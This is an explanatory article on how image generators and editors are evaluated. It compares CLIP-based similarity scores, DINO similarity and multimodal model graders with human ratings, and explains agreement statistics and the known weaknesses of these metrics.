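# Automated judges for image generation and editing: CLIP similarity scores, GPT-4o grading and human studies compared

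## What the judges measure, and how agreement with people is scored

An image generator is a computer model that produces a picture from a written description. An image editor alters an existing picture according to a written instruction. People who build or buy these systems want scores to compare them or to tell whether a new version improves on the old one. Thousands of different images would suit the prompt "a panda making latte art", so there is no single correct picture to check the output against. The score has to come from a judge, meaning anything that scores or ranks images, whether a formula, a model or a person.

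Human judgement remains the reference, but it is slow and expensive, and there is now too much testing for people to do it all. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well image generators follow prompts, analysed 1.94 million pass-or-fail verdicts on about 410,000 images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that reads both text and images, gave all the verdicts. Human annotators labelled 1,200 cases, so confidence in the 1.94 million verdicts depends on how Gemini's verdicts compared with the human labels in those cases.

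### Three tasks and three kinds of judge

*ImagenHub* (Ku, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes each task as a function of its inputs. Text-to-image generation is y = f(p), where p is the prompt and y is the output image. Editing by instruction is y = f(p, I), where I is the source image and the model has to work out which region the instruction concerns. Subject-driven generation is y = f(S, p), where S is a set of usually three to five pictures of one particular subject. For example, given pictures of somebody's dog, the prompt might ask for that dog in the hall of mirrors at Versailles. A judge that sees only the prompt and the result cannot detect that an edit has swapped the background, or that the generated dog is a different dog.

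The cheapest automated judge is the CLIP text score, which measures how similar an image is to its prompt. CLIP is a model that turns images and texts into vectors (embeddings) in one shared space, and its training pulled matching images and captions close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and the prompt's embedding.

A multimodal grader is a general language model that accepts images and scores or compares them on request. *VIEScore* (2023) is an early example. According to *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey by Zang, Jiang and colleagues, it gives OpenAI's GPT-4V the original picture, the instruction and the result, and asks for a score and a written reason. Later work used stronger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini.

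In ImagenHub, three human raters mark each image 0, 0.5 or 1 against a written guideline. Two other kinds of automated judge fall somewhere between CLIP similarity scores and GPT-4o grading. One is a model trained on people's past choices between images, and the other is a score computed from a vision model's answers to questions about the prompt.

### Four qualities, and why one number cannot carry them

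Prompt alignment is how fully an image shows what its prompt asks for. Visual quality is how well the image is executed, so blur, artifacts and six-fingered hands lower it. Aesthetic appeal is how attractive people find the image, and an image with such flaws can still be very attractive. For edits, content preservation is how well the editor leaves unchanged whatever the instruction did not mention.

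Some studies assess these separately. In *WeGenBench*, a benchmark of text-to-image models, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts compare pairs of images for alignment and for aesthetics in independent passes, so that one judgment would not influence the other. The experts could declare a tie on alignment, since two images may satisfy a prompt equally well, but had to pick a winner on aesthetics. In the team's automated aesthetic grading, a structural fault such as a deformed limb caps the grade, however good the rest of the image looks.

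The qualities also conflict. Zang and colleagues point out that successfully replacing one object with another must change many pixels, and so must score badly on any measure of similarity to the source. An editor that returns the photograph unchanged scores perfectly on the same measure. Averaging scores for different qualities does not solve this problem. If a judge gives marks out of five for following the instruction, visual quality and preservation, the unchanged photograph could earn 1, 5 and 5, which has the same mean (3.7) as a decent edit with 4, 4 and 3.

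ImagenHub uses a stricter rule. Its semantic consistency score is the lowest of the marks for the separate conditions (prompt, source image, subject), so passing one condition cannot make up for failing another. The overall score is the geometric mean, √(consistency × perceptual quality), which is zero when either part is zero, so the untouched photograph now scores zero. However, someone making a product photograph or a poster would want to know which part fell short, and the overall score doesn't show this. A score of 0.71 may mean a faithful image with middling execution or a flawless image that only half follows the request.

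### The measures of agreement

Researchers use several measures of how well an automated judge's scores match people's scores for the same images, and results from different measures are not interchangeable.

| Measure | What it compares | Value that chance gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | How closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores | 0 |
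| Kendall's τ | Pairs of images in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order, as a share of all pairs | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs on which the judge gives the same answer as people | 1/2 without ties, 1/3 with "tie" as a third answer |
| Cohen's κ | Matching labels from two raters, beyond what luck would produce | 0 |
| Krippendorff's α | Disagreement among two or more raters, relative to what luck would produce | 0 |
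| AUROC | Probability that a randomly drawn good image outscores a randomly drawn bad one | 1/2 |

All seven reach 1 when agreement is perfect. The three correlations run down to −1, for a judge that reverses the human order.

Pearson's r is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and a single extreme value can inflate it. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ use only the order of the scores. If no scores tie, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means that the judge orders 70% of pairs as people do.

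None of the three correlations detects a difference in level. Two raters can correlate perfectly while one scores consistently higher than the other, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, a study of the planning text that some generators write before producing an image. They had two vision-language models score the same 3,110 images from 0 to 2. One model averaged 1.15 and the other 1.45, and they gave identical scores to only 67% of images, yet both ranked the experimental conditions in the same order. The difference in level did not affect that ranking, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who discards every image below a fixed score.

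Allowing ties changes how accurate a judge can be by guessing. Without ties, a coin flip orders half of all pairs correctly. When "tie" is a permitted answer, a judge that picks at random among the three answers is right a third of the time, so 45% accuracy is better than random guessing. A judge that always answers "tie" can score higher still if ties are common. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows this for machine translation metrics. In one of its datasets, the human scores tied on about 53% of pairs, so a dummy metric that always answered "tie" scored 0.534, level with the weakest real metric in the comparison. A coin flip that never declared a tie would score about 0.23 on that dataset.

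This matters for image judges because they differ greatly in how often they tie. Cosine similarities have many decimal places and almost never repeat, while a language model that grades in whole numbers gives the same score very often. In the same translation data, a grader based on GPT-4 tied on about 70% of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues therefore propose tie calibration, which treats any two scores closer than some threshold as tied and picks the threshold that gives the metric its best accuracy. This makes the comparison fairer, but it tunes each metric on the test data. In one of two language pairs they examined, a threshold chosen on one year's data did not carry over to the next.

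Cohen's κ applies when two raters attach labels, for instance "pass" and "fail". It subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each pass 90% of images at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). κ corrects for this chance agreement, so if the raters actually agree on 86%, κ is only 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. A judge can therefore agree with people often and still have a low κ. In Wang and colleagues' human check, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched the majority of annotators on 76% of cases, but its κ was 0.21. For ordered scales, such as 0, 1 and 2, a weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses.

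Krippendorff's α is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with ordered scales, missing ratings and any number of raters, which suits crowdsourced studies where no rater sees every image.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits a judge that outputs a continuous score when people have given a yes-or-no label, and it needs no cut-off. Liang and colleagues compute a version using only the image pairs where both the people and the judge picked a winner. Excluding ties is a reasonable way to be fair to judges that tie often, but it means the result is not comparable with a three-way accuracy.

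### Single images and whole generators

A judge can be good at ranking generators and bad at ranking images. Take two generators, A and B, with three images each:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scores from people | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A, scores from the judge | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| B, scores from people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B, scores from the judge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

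The judge's average scores rank A above B, as people's do, so agreement at the system level is perfect here. Within each generator, however, the judge ranks the images in exactly the opposite order from people, for a correlation of −1. Pooling all six images gives a Pearson's r of about 0.38, a weakly positive figure that reflects neither result.

Image-level agreement is agreement on single images or pairs of images, and it depends on how the images are grouped. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish three ways to compute it: over all outputs pooled, within each system and then averaged, or within each prompt and then averaged. In the example, if both generators made images 1, 2 and 3 from the same three prompts, both the judge and people score A's image higher on every prompt, so the correlation within prompts is +1. The same twelve scores give a correlation of 0.38 when pooled and −1 within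 systems.

Agreement with people is usually higher at the system level, because averaging over many images cancels random errors. In machine translation, BLEU, an old metric that counts overlapping word sequences, correlated above 0.9 with people on whole systems translating into English but below 0.5 on single segments, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019). Among image judges, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a κ of 0.21 on single cases, but its ranking of ten generators had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking.

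Averaging over more images does not remove a judge's systematic errors. If a judge scores one generator's style too high, that generator's average will still be too high after ten thousand images. In Liang and colleagues' aesthetic comparison, HPSv3, a model fitted to human preferences, reached an AUROC of 0.60 on pairs, modestly above chance, but its ranking of the 16 generators had a Spearman correlation of only 0.24 with the human ranking.

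Such comparisons also include few generators, which may be easy to tell apart. The ten generators in Wang and colleagues' check had human scores from 60.8 to 94.2, and much of a high correlation can come from ranking the old models below the new ones. The human ranking is also unstable when it is based on too few images. When the same team recomputed it from random subsets of 100 to 200 labelled cases, its average correlation with their full ranking was only 0.59 to 0.73. It took about 600 cases to reach 0.90.

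A leaderboard needs a judge that agrees with people at the system level. Picking the best of four candidate images, filtering training data and rewarding a generator during training all require the judge to be right about individual images, and a high system-level correlation is poor evidence that it is.

### Agreement between people as the yardstick

Human opinion is the only standard for most of these qualities. Visual appeal depends on the viewer, and people can disagree even about whether an image shows a crowded street. A judge's agreement with people therefore means little unless we know how well they agree with each other. ImagenHub, which used trained raters and a written guideline, reports agreement between raters (α) above 0.4 for 76% of the models tested and considers this high.

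Two recent studies show that similar agreement scores can mean different things, depending on how well people agree with each other. In Xu and colleagues' human check, four annotators marked 168 images from 0 to 2 for how well each matched a description. The automated judge, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, reached a weighted κ between 0.53 and 0.58 with the individual annotators. The annotators averaged only 0.53 with each other, so the judge did about as well as another person would have. In Wang and colleagues' check, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a κ of 0.53 with the majority of five annotators. This was well below the annotators' own average of 0.78 when each was compared with the majority of the other four.

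Judges are also likely to fail where people disagree with each other. Across the ten kinds of requirement that Wang and colleagues tested, Gemini's accuracy correlated closely with the annotators' agreement among themselves (r = 0.97), with logical reasoning lowest and style highest.

An automated judge can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other. Suppose each rater's score is the image's true quality plus independent noise, and any two raters correlate at 0.4. Both scores in that comparison are noisy. A judge that reported the true quality would add no noise, so it would correlate with a single rater at √0.4, or 0.63, which is the upper limit in this example. Averaging three raters cancels some of their noise and raises the limit to 0.82.

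Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed by simulation that a classifier can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labelled examples at random, with probabilities that depended on a single variable, and a simple classifier was trained on the labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.16, while the classifier agreed with them at about 0.35. The annotators' agreement still predicted the classifier's performance across runs (r = 0.48). The classifier's advantage shrank, and could reverse, when the annotators relied on a second variable that was missing from the classifier's input. An image judge that misses something people notice has the same disadvantage.

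Xu and colleagues' judge shows the effect on real images. Its κ rose to 0.73 against the majority of the four annotators, higher than the κ between any two annotators. That comparison somewhat favors the judge, because a majority of four is a steadier target than one person. A fairer comparison correlates each annotator with the average of the other three. Those correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.66, while the judge's correlation with the average of all four was 0.70. The judge's target is still steadier because it includes one more rater. Wang and colleagues call their own leave-one-out figure a calibration reference for the same reason.

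A judge that beats individual people on overall agreement can still be wrong on a particular question. Xu and colleagues then tested whether images made from a short reference description were better than images made from the generator's own plan. On 40 prompts, the difference was 0.38 points on the two-point scale in the judge's scores and 0.03 in two human annotators' scores for the same images.

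## CLIP scores between an image and its prompt

The CLIP text score uses vectors from CLIP, a model trained to find the caption that belongs to a photograph. Most of the score's failures on generated images result from that training.

### How CLIP learned to match images with texts

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, mostly words and article titles from English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

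CLIP has two separate neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that each output one vector. In ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, each vector has 512 numbers. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1 and then computes their cosine similarity. This last step is the only one that compares the image with the text, because neither encoder has access to the other's input.

During training, CLIP processes 32,768 pairs at a time. For each image it computes the cosine with all 32,768 texts in the batch and converts the cosines into probabilities:

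p(right text) = exp(100 × cos(image, right text)) / Σ exp(100 × cos(image, text)), summed over every text in the batch

Contrastive training adjusts both encoders to raise this probability and the equivalent probability of picking the right image for a given text. The factor of 100 is also learned, and Radford and colleagues capped it at that value to keep training stable.

OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions because models learned faster this way than by predicting the captions' words. Its first attempt, a model that predicted each caption word by word, learned to recognise everyday object categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Replacing prediction with matching made learning another four times as efficient. The finished model was very good at naming what a picture contains. By comparing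 photographs with category names, it correctly classified 76.2% of images on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without training on any of the test's labelled examples. But a model can do well at matching by extracting just enough from a caption to distinguish it from the 32,767 others in the same training batch, nearly all of which describe something else.

### From a cosine to CLIPScore

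Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a published metric:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

If two candidate images have cosines of 0.30 and 0.28 with their prompt, their CLIPScores are 0.75 and 0.70. Multiplying by 2.5 makes the numbers easier to read without changing their order. Hessel and colleagues had observed cosines from roughly 0 to 0.4, so the multiplier stretches them over roughly 0 to 1. They never observed a negative cosine and included the max as a precaution. They also put "A photo depicts" before each text, which slightly improved agreement with people.

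The raw values sit in a narrow band, even though a cosine can go up to 1, partly because the training formula multiplies each cosine by 100. Suppose that all 32,767 wrong texts have the same cosine with an image. If the right text's cosine is only 0.15 higher, its probability is already 99%, because e¹⁵ is about 100 times 32,767. Training rewards this lead over the wrong texts, whatever the absolute level, so a small lead is enough.

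The other reason is the "modality gap". *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy two separate regions of the shared space. On 5,000 captioned photographs, the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. This distance limits how high the average score can be. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 × (1 − cosine), and its average over matched pairs cannot be smaller than the squared distance between the centres, 0.82² or 0.67. The average cosine of these pairs therefore cannot exceed 0.66, however good the captions are.

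Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues attribute it partly to the encoders' random starting weights, which place image and text vectors in different narrow cones, and partly to contrastive training, which keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap remained at the end of a simulation that removed the proposed causes other than contrastive training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the competing accounts and concludes that nobody has yet explained the mechanism.

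A CLIP score's zero point and spread depend on the trained model that produced it. Hessel and colleagues warn that their rescaling fits only ViT-B/32, and that a larger CLIP model could have a different distribution of cosines. Comparing a cosine of 0.30 from one version with 0.28 from another therefore doesn't show which image is better.

Papers also report the score on different scales. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a CLIPScore of 0.76 for real photographs with their captions. *When Cultures Meet* (Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.30 for generated images with English prompts, but it describes the score as a cosine running from −1 to 1, so it seems to leave out the multiplier of 2.5. With the multiplier, 0.30 becomes 0.75. Other papers multiply by a further 100 and report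 values such as 61.3.

### What the 2021 paper tested

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions. Earlier caption metrics compared a machine's caption with several human-written captions of the same photograph. CLIPScore compares the caption with only the photograph, yet its scores matched human judgments better than those of most metrics that used human captions.

Hessel and colleagues mainly tested CLIPScore on Flickr8K-Expert, a set of 5,664 photograph-caption pairs. Three people graded each pair from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (no errors). CLIPScore reached a Kendall's τ of 51.2 with these grades, on a scale where 100 is perfect. SPICE, a widely used metric that compares the objects and relations in two captions, reached 44.9 with the help of human captions. These figures depend heavily on how the grades are combined. When Hessel and colleagues averaged the three grades for each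 pair before computing τ, instead of treating them as separate data points, SPICE rose from 44.9 to 52.9. The 51.2 is therefore comparable only with figures computed in the same way.

In another test, each photograph had a correct caption and a copy of that caption with one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore preferred the correct caption 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Memorised training images do not seem to explain such results, since CLIPScore was also tested on 250 of the researchers' own photographs, which had never been online, and picked the caption preferred by at least two of three raters in 86% of cases.

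CLIPScore was less accurate when the captions differed in subtler ways. On Pascal-50S, a set of caption pairs that people had compared, it chose correctly 99.3% of the time when one caption was plainly wrong for the photograph. When both captions were correct, it matched people's preference 56.5% of the time, and chance would give 50%. It also did poorly on news photographs, where good captions often contain facts the image doesn't show. There it matched people's judgments 65% of the time, while an old metric that compares the caption with the published one reached 93%.

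All of these tests hold the picture fixed and vary the text, whereas comparing image generators means scoring several pictures against one prompt. Most of the pictures in the 2021 tests were also ordinary photographs. The paper does not show that CLIPScore can rank generated images.

### Generated images that outscore photographs

Otani and colleagues took 1,000 captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and had four generators make an image from each. Three crowdworkers rated each image, including the original photographs, from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the caption.

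| Source of the images | Match with caption, rated by people | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.78 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| LAFITE | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| CogView2 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| GLIDE (small public version) | 2.96 | 0.68 |

People rated the photographs best, but CLIPScore ranked them third and LAFITE first. People rated LAFITE's images more than a point below the photographs for matching the caption, and gave them the lowest realism rating of all, 1.77 out of 5.

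LAFITE's score is due largely to its training objective, part of which came from CLIP. LAFITE therefore learned to make images that CLIP places close to the prompt, whether or not people see the resemblance. Stable Diffusion had no such objective and still outscored the photographs. Otani and colleagues suggest that the score is saturated, because even a genuine photograph and its caption lie some distance apart in CLIP's space, and Stable Diffusion's images already fall within that distance of their prompts. Photographs may also score lower because they show things their captions leave out. A photograph of a kitchen, for example, contains many unmentioned objects that affect the image vector, and a generator working from the caption is less likely to add them.

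CLIPScore did agree with people in ranking GLIDE and CogView2 below Stable Diffusion, but the differences are tiny. Without the multiplier, the scores in the table range from a cosine of 0.27 to 0.33, and the photographs score less than 0.01 below Stable Diffusion.

### Word order, and which adjective goes with which noun

An image that matches the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere" must show both objects, each in the right colour, with the cube on top. CLIP is weak at matching colours to objects and at judging how objects are arranged, and two test sets from 2022 measured this weakness.

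*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 puzzles, each with two images and two captions. The two captions use the same words in a different order, as in "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The text score is the share of puzzles in which a model picks the right caption for each image. The image score is the share in which it picks the right image for each caption. The group score is the share in which it does both.

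| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

The image score is the one that resembles judging generators, since it tests whether a model can pick which of two pictures fits a prompt. CLIP scored 10.5, well below the 25 expected from random guessing, which gets both captions right a quarter of the time. A model that gives the same image the higher score whatever the caption never gets both right. If two captions with the same words get nearly the same vector, the same image will usually score higher for both. Thrush and colleagues found the most extreme case in the few puzzles whose two images came from one photo series, with the same people and background, where CLIP's image score was zero. Candidates that a generator makes from a single prompt often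 resemble each other in the same way.

Winoground is small, and some of its puzzles test more than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), another analysis found that 19.5% of the puzzles need complex reasoning about the picture and the text, and 12.5% contain unusual or barely grammatical text.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems with more than 50,000 simple cases, called ARO (attribution, relation and order). Each case pairs an image with a correct caption and a rearranged one, so guessing gives 50%. When the captions swapped two adjectives ("the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door"), CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time. When they swapped the two objects in a relation ("the horse is eating the grass"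 against the reverse), it scored about 60%; the paper gives 59% in one place and 63% in another. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", it scored 49%. Other models of the time could do the adjective test, including BLIP, which scored 88%, but every model tested failed on left and right.

These results are consistent with the 87.2% on swapped nouns. CLIP is sensitive to which words a caption contains. Changing "motorcycle" to "bicycle" changes those words, while exchanging two words within the caption changes only their order.

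Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to the training task. A model can pick the right caption for a photo of a horse eating grass by matching "horse" and "grass". Encoding which one eats the other would help only if the batch also contained a caption about grass eating a horse, and web data contains almost no such pairs. They tested this by shuffling all the words in COCO's captions and using CLIP to find the right photograph among 5,000. Its first choice was right 30.1% of the time with intact captions and 20.5% with shuffled ones. The paper describes the losses across models as marginal, which understates the drop for CLIP, but CLIP still kept about two thirds of its accuracy without the original word order.

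### Counting, negation and words inside the picture

CLIP has a similar difficulty with numbers. Radford and colleagues themselves reported that it was weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes, which people find easy. A training batch seldom contains two captions that differ only in "three dogs" or "four dogs", so the matching task gives little reward for counting.

For the same reason, CLIP scores are probably unreliable for prompts that contain negation. Captions rarely mention what is missing from a picture, so CLIP's training data contains few examples of it. If the text vector mainly records which words occur, a street full of cars will match the prompt "a street with no cars" well. This is an inference from CLIP's training rather than a measured result, since ARO does not cover negation.

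Radford and colleagues list text recognition among the skills CLIP learned in training, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) links this to captions that repeat words printed in the image. For example, a picture of a book cover on the web often comes with the book's title, so matching the printed letters to the caption is an easy way to find the right pair. This skill is useful when a prompt asks for a sign with a particular word on it. In other cases it can make the score misleading, because an image with "golden retriever" written across it may score well without a convincing dog.

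### Long prompts, other languages and small details

A CLIP score usually doesn't reflect the end of a long prompt. Radford and colleagues capped the text at 76 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save computation, and the released model accepts 77, including the markers for the start and end of the text. This is room for perhaps fifty English words, and software that computes the score usually cuts off the rest. If the last sentence of a long prompt asks for snow on the roof, an image without snow may score just as well. Bhalerao and colleagues worked around the limit by having a language model condense each prompt to 77 tokens, which was also the most that one of their generators could take.

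*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of data filtering with CLIP, notes that CLIP was trained on English text. Bhalerao and colleagues measured an alignment score of 0.31 for images made from English prompts and 0.14 for Hindi. They suggest that the difference may come from the amount of training data in each language. That could well be true of the generator, but it also applies to CLIP, which would give even a perfect image a low score if it understands little Hindi.

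The ViT-B/32 image encoder shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. A generated image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels loses about 95% of its pixels. A face 100 pixels wide ends up 22 pixels wide, smaller than a single patch, so malformed eyes or a misspelled shop sign may vanish before scoring. Radford and colleagues also trained a version at 336 pixels, which they found performed best overall, but it still discards about 89% of the pixels in the same image.

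### How much later versions repair

If the training task causes CLIP's trouble with word order, changing the task should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, adding wrong captions made by swapping words in the right ones, and photographs that closely resembled each other. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, up from CLIP's 63%, and 71% on adjectives, up from 62%. Further training on the same data without the additions raised the relations score to only 64%, so the gain came from the harder alternatives. But the swaps in NegCLIP's training closely resemble those in the test, so its scores probably overstate the improvement. NegCLIP also remained at 50% on left and right, and fell from 56% to 29% on "behind".

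Using a larger encoder does not always bring CLIP scores closer to human ratings. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) compared scores with people's alignment ratings on 955 generated images. The original ViT-B/32 had a Pearson correlation of 0.185 with the ratings, while ViT-H/14, a much larger CLIP-type model that other researchers had trained on two billion image-text pairs, had 0.171. The larger model was, however, better at detecting a wrong noun in captions of photographs.

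Nam and colleagues improved the same large model's agreement with human ratings by analyzing the prompt word by word. Their method uses gradients inside the text encoder to compute how much each word raises or lowers the cosine. Words that lower it past a threshold count as mismatched. Their F-CLIPScore adds up these negative contributions and weights the sum by one minus the overall cosine. With ViT-H/14, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.171 to 0.368, and the rank correlation from 0.085 to 0.433, with no further training and little loss of speed. F-CLIPScore thus performed about as well as PickScore, a model fitted to people's choices between images.

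A correlation of 0.37 is still low, and the old weaknesses remain. Human annotators marked the words that each image failed to show, and F-CLIPScore's method found 34% of the marked nouns, 13% of the prepositions and 8% of the numbers. The method can only recover information that CLIP's vectors contain, and CLIP's training did little to reward encoding the number of objects or their positions relative to each other.

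### Where the score is still useful

CLIPScore remains a fast way to detect gross mismatches. The best evidence that it can detect them is its 99.3% accuracy on plainly wrong captions, although that result comes from photographs. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring the 410,000 images that Wang and colleagues had Gemini grade would take less than two hours. A team could use CLIPScore to find generated images that have nothing to do with their prompts, or to catch a fault that paired images with the wrong prompts.

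The largest use of this kind is filtering training data. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to discard poorly matched pairs when it built LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image-text pairs. Such filtering needs only a rough threshold, and a few mistakes among billions of pairs do limited damage. But open CLIP models trained on LAION data were trained on pairs that had passed the original CLIP's filter. When two such models give an image similar scores, the second score adds less confirmation than one from an independent judge would.

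A threshold only applies to scores computed with the same CLIP version, text prefix and scaling, and is best set on a few hundred images that people have labelled. If a short English prompt and its image score below the threshold, they probably have little to do with each other. Small differences between scores above the threshold are a poor basis for choosing between images, and a generator trained to raise its CLIP score can score high without satisfying the prompt.

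## CLIP similarity between two images

Two other CLIP scores, unlike the text score, use the original picture. The CLIP image score measures how similar the edited picture is to the original, and the CLIP directional score measures whether the picture changed as instructed.

### The two formulas

If E is CLIP's embedding of an image or a text, the scores for an edit are:

CLIP image score = cos(E(edited image), E(source image))

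CLIP directional score = cos(E(edited image) − E(source image), E(target caption) − E(source caption))

Suppose the source caption is "photograph of a girl riding a horse" and the target caption replaces the horse with a dragon. Subtracting the source caption's embedding from the target caption's gives a vector in CLIP's space that represents this replacement. Subtracting the source image's embedding from the edited image's gives a vector that represents the change in the picture. The directional score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the edit moved the picture away from the target.

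An instruction such as "make it afternoon" describes neither the source image nor the edited one, so the captions must come from elsewhere. *InstructDiffusion* (2023) used one model to caption the source image and GPT-3.5 to write the target caption. A mistake in either caption can change an edit's score.

Each subtraction is between two image embeddings or two text embeddings, so any constant offset between CLIP's image and text embeddings cancels out. The scores are still low, probably because the difference between the image embeddings also includes changes not described in the captions. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing*, Mao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested a dozen editors on one benchmark, and the best averaged only 0.133.

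### From a training loss to a benchmark

The directional score began as a training loss. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) aimed to turn a generator of, say, dog pictures into a generator of cat pictures using only words. Training the generator to maximise similarity to the word "cat" failed because it learned pixel-level perturbations that raised the score, and because the loss did not reward producing more than one picture.

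They kept a frozen copy of the original generator and compared its pictures with those of the version in training. The loss is 1 minus the directional score. A generator that always produced the same cat would do badly, because the arrows from many different dogs to one cat point in different directions. This protection comes from averaging over many source pictures, so it doesn't apply when the formula scores a single edit.

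Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, used both scores to build and test an editor that follows written instructions. They generated 100 before-and-after image pairs for each pair of captions. Among other checks, they discarded image pairs with an image score below 0.75 or a directional score below 0.2. They kept up to four of the rest, favoring high directional scores. They also used the two scores to compare the editor with an older method, SDEdit. This may have favored InstructPix2Pix, since they had used the same scores to select its training examples. Similar filters remain common, and Zang and colleagues describe CLIP image similarity as a check on training data for object removal.

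### Why DreamBooth added DINO

DreamBooth is a method of subject-driven generation that trains an image generator further on a few photographs of the subject. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (*DreamBooth*, 2022) scored its pictures by averaging the CLIP image score over all pairs of generated and real images. They noted that this score can miss differences between subjects with similar descriptions, such as two different yellow clocks, because CLIP learned from descriptions. For the same reason, CLIP can give two different dogs of one breed almost the same embedding.

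They therefore added DINO, an image encoder that learns without captions or category labels. It is trained to recognise altered versions of the same picture, such as cropped or recoloured ones. This task does not reward it for treating all dogs alike. DINO similarity, like CLIP similarity, is the cosine between two image embeddings.

| Images compared with the subject's photographs | DINO similarity | CLIP image score |
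|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.774 | 0.885 |
| DreamBooth with Imagen | 0.696 | 0.812 |
| DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 |
| Textual Inversion with Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.780 |

People preferred DreamBooth's likenesses to those of Textual Inversion, a rival method, by about three to one. When both methods used the same generator, their scores differed by 0.099 on DINO but only 0.023 on CLIP. On individual pictures, however, DINO's correlation with human preference was only slightly higher than CLIP's, at 0.32 against 0.27.

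Both encoders also process the whole picture, including the background. Ruiz and colleagues tested DreamBooth with and without a technique that discourages copying of the reference photographs. Without it, the pictures were less varied and stayed closer to the original surroundings, yet they scored higher on both DINO (0.712 against 0.684) and CLIP (0.828 against 0.815). *ADIEE* (2025), a paper on training a scorer for edits, adds that both encoders often miss fine details.

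### The untouched photograph

Like any measure of similarity to the source, the CLIP image score is highest when the photograph is unchanged. The CLIP score and DINO similarity are both exactly 1 in that case.

The directional score is undefined in this case because the image arrow has length zero and the cosine formula divides by that length. *ADIEE* sensibly treats the score as zero, but this only covers exact copies. Many editors compress and rebuild the picture even when they make no visible change, which leaves a tiny arrow in an arbitrary direction. The cosine ignores the arrow's length, so if the captions' arrow is (1, 0), image changes of (0.001, 0.001) and (0.3, 0.3) both score 0.71.

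The directional score also fails in the opposite way, by rewarding edits that change too much. *Preserve or Modify?* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) compared good edits with images generated from the target caption alone. It reports that the score failed on 63% of 100 cases from the TEdBench benchmark and 35% of 1,053 cases from the MagicBrush benchmark.

The text score does not reliably detect an unedited photograph either. If the target caption is "girl with horse at sunset in front of city", a photograph of a girl with a horse at sunset already matches most of it. *h-Edit* (2025) suggests this is why a correct edit may raise the text score only slightly, while an accidental change elsewhere can lower it a lot. In its experiments, two methods that handled difficult edits better had lower text scores than a more cautious one. Whole-picture DINO similarity has the related fault of penalising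 a correct change of background, even if the editor preserves the foreground perfectly.

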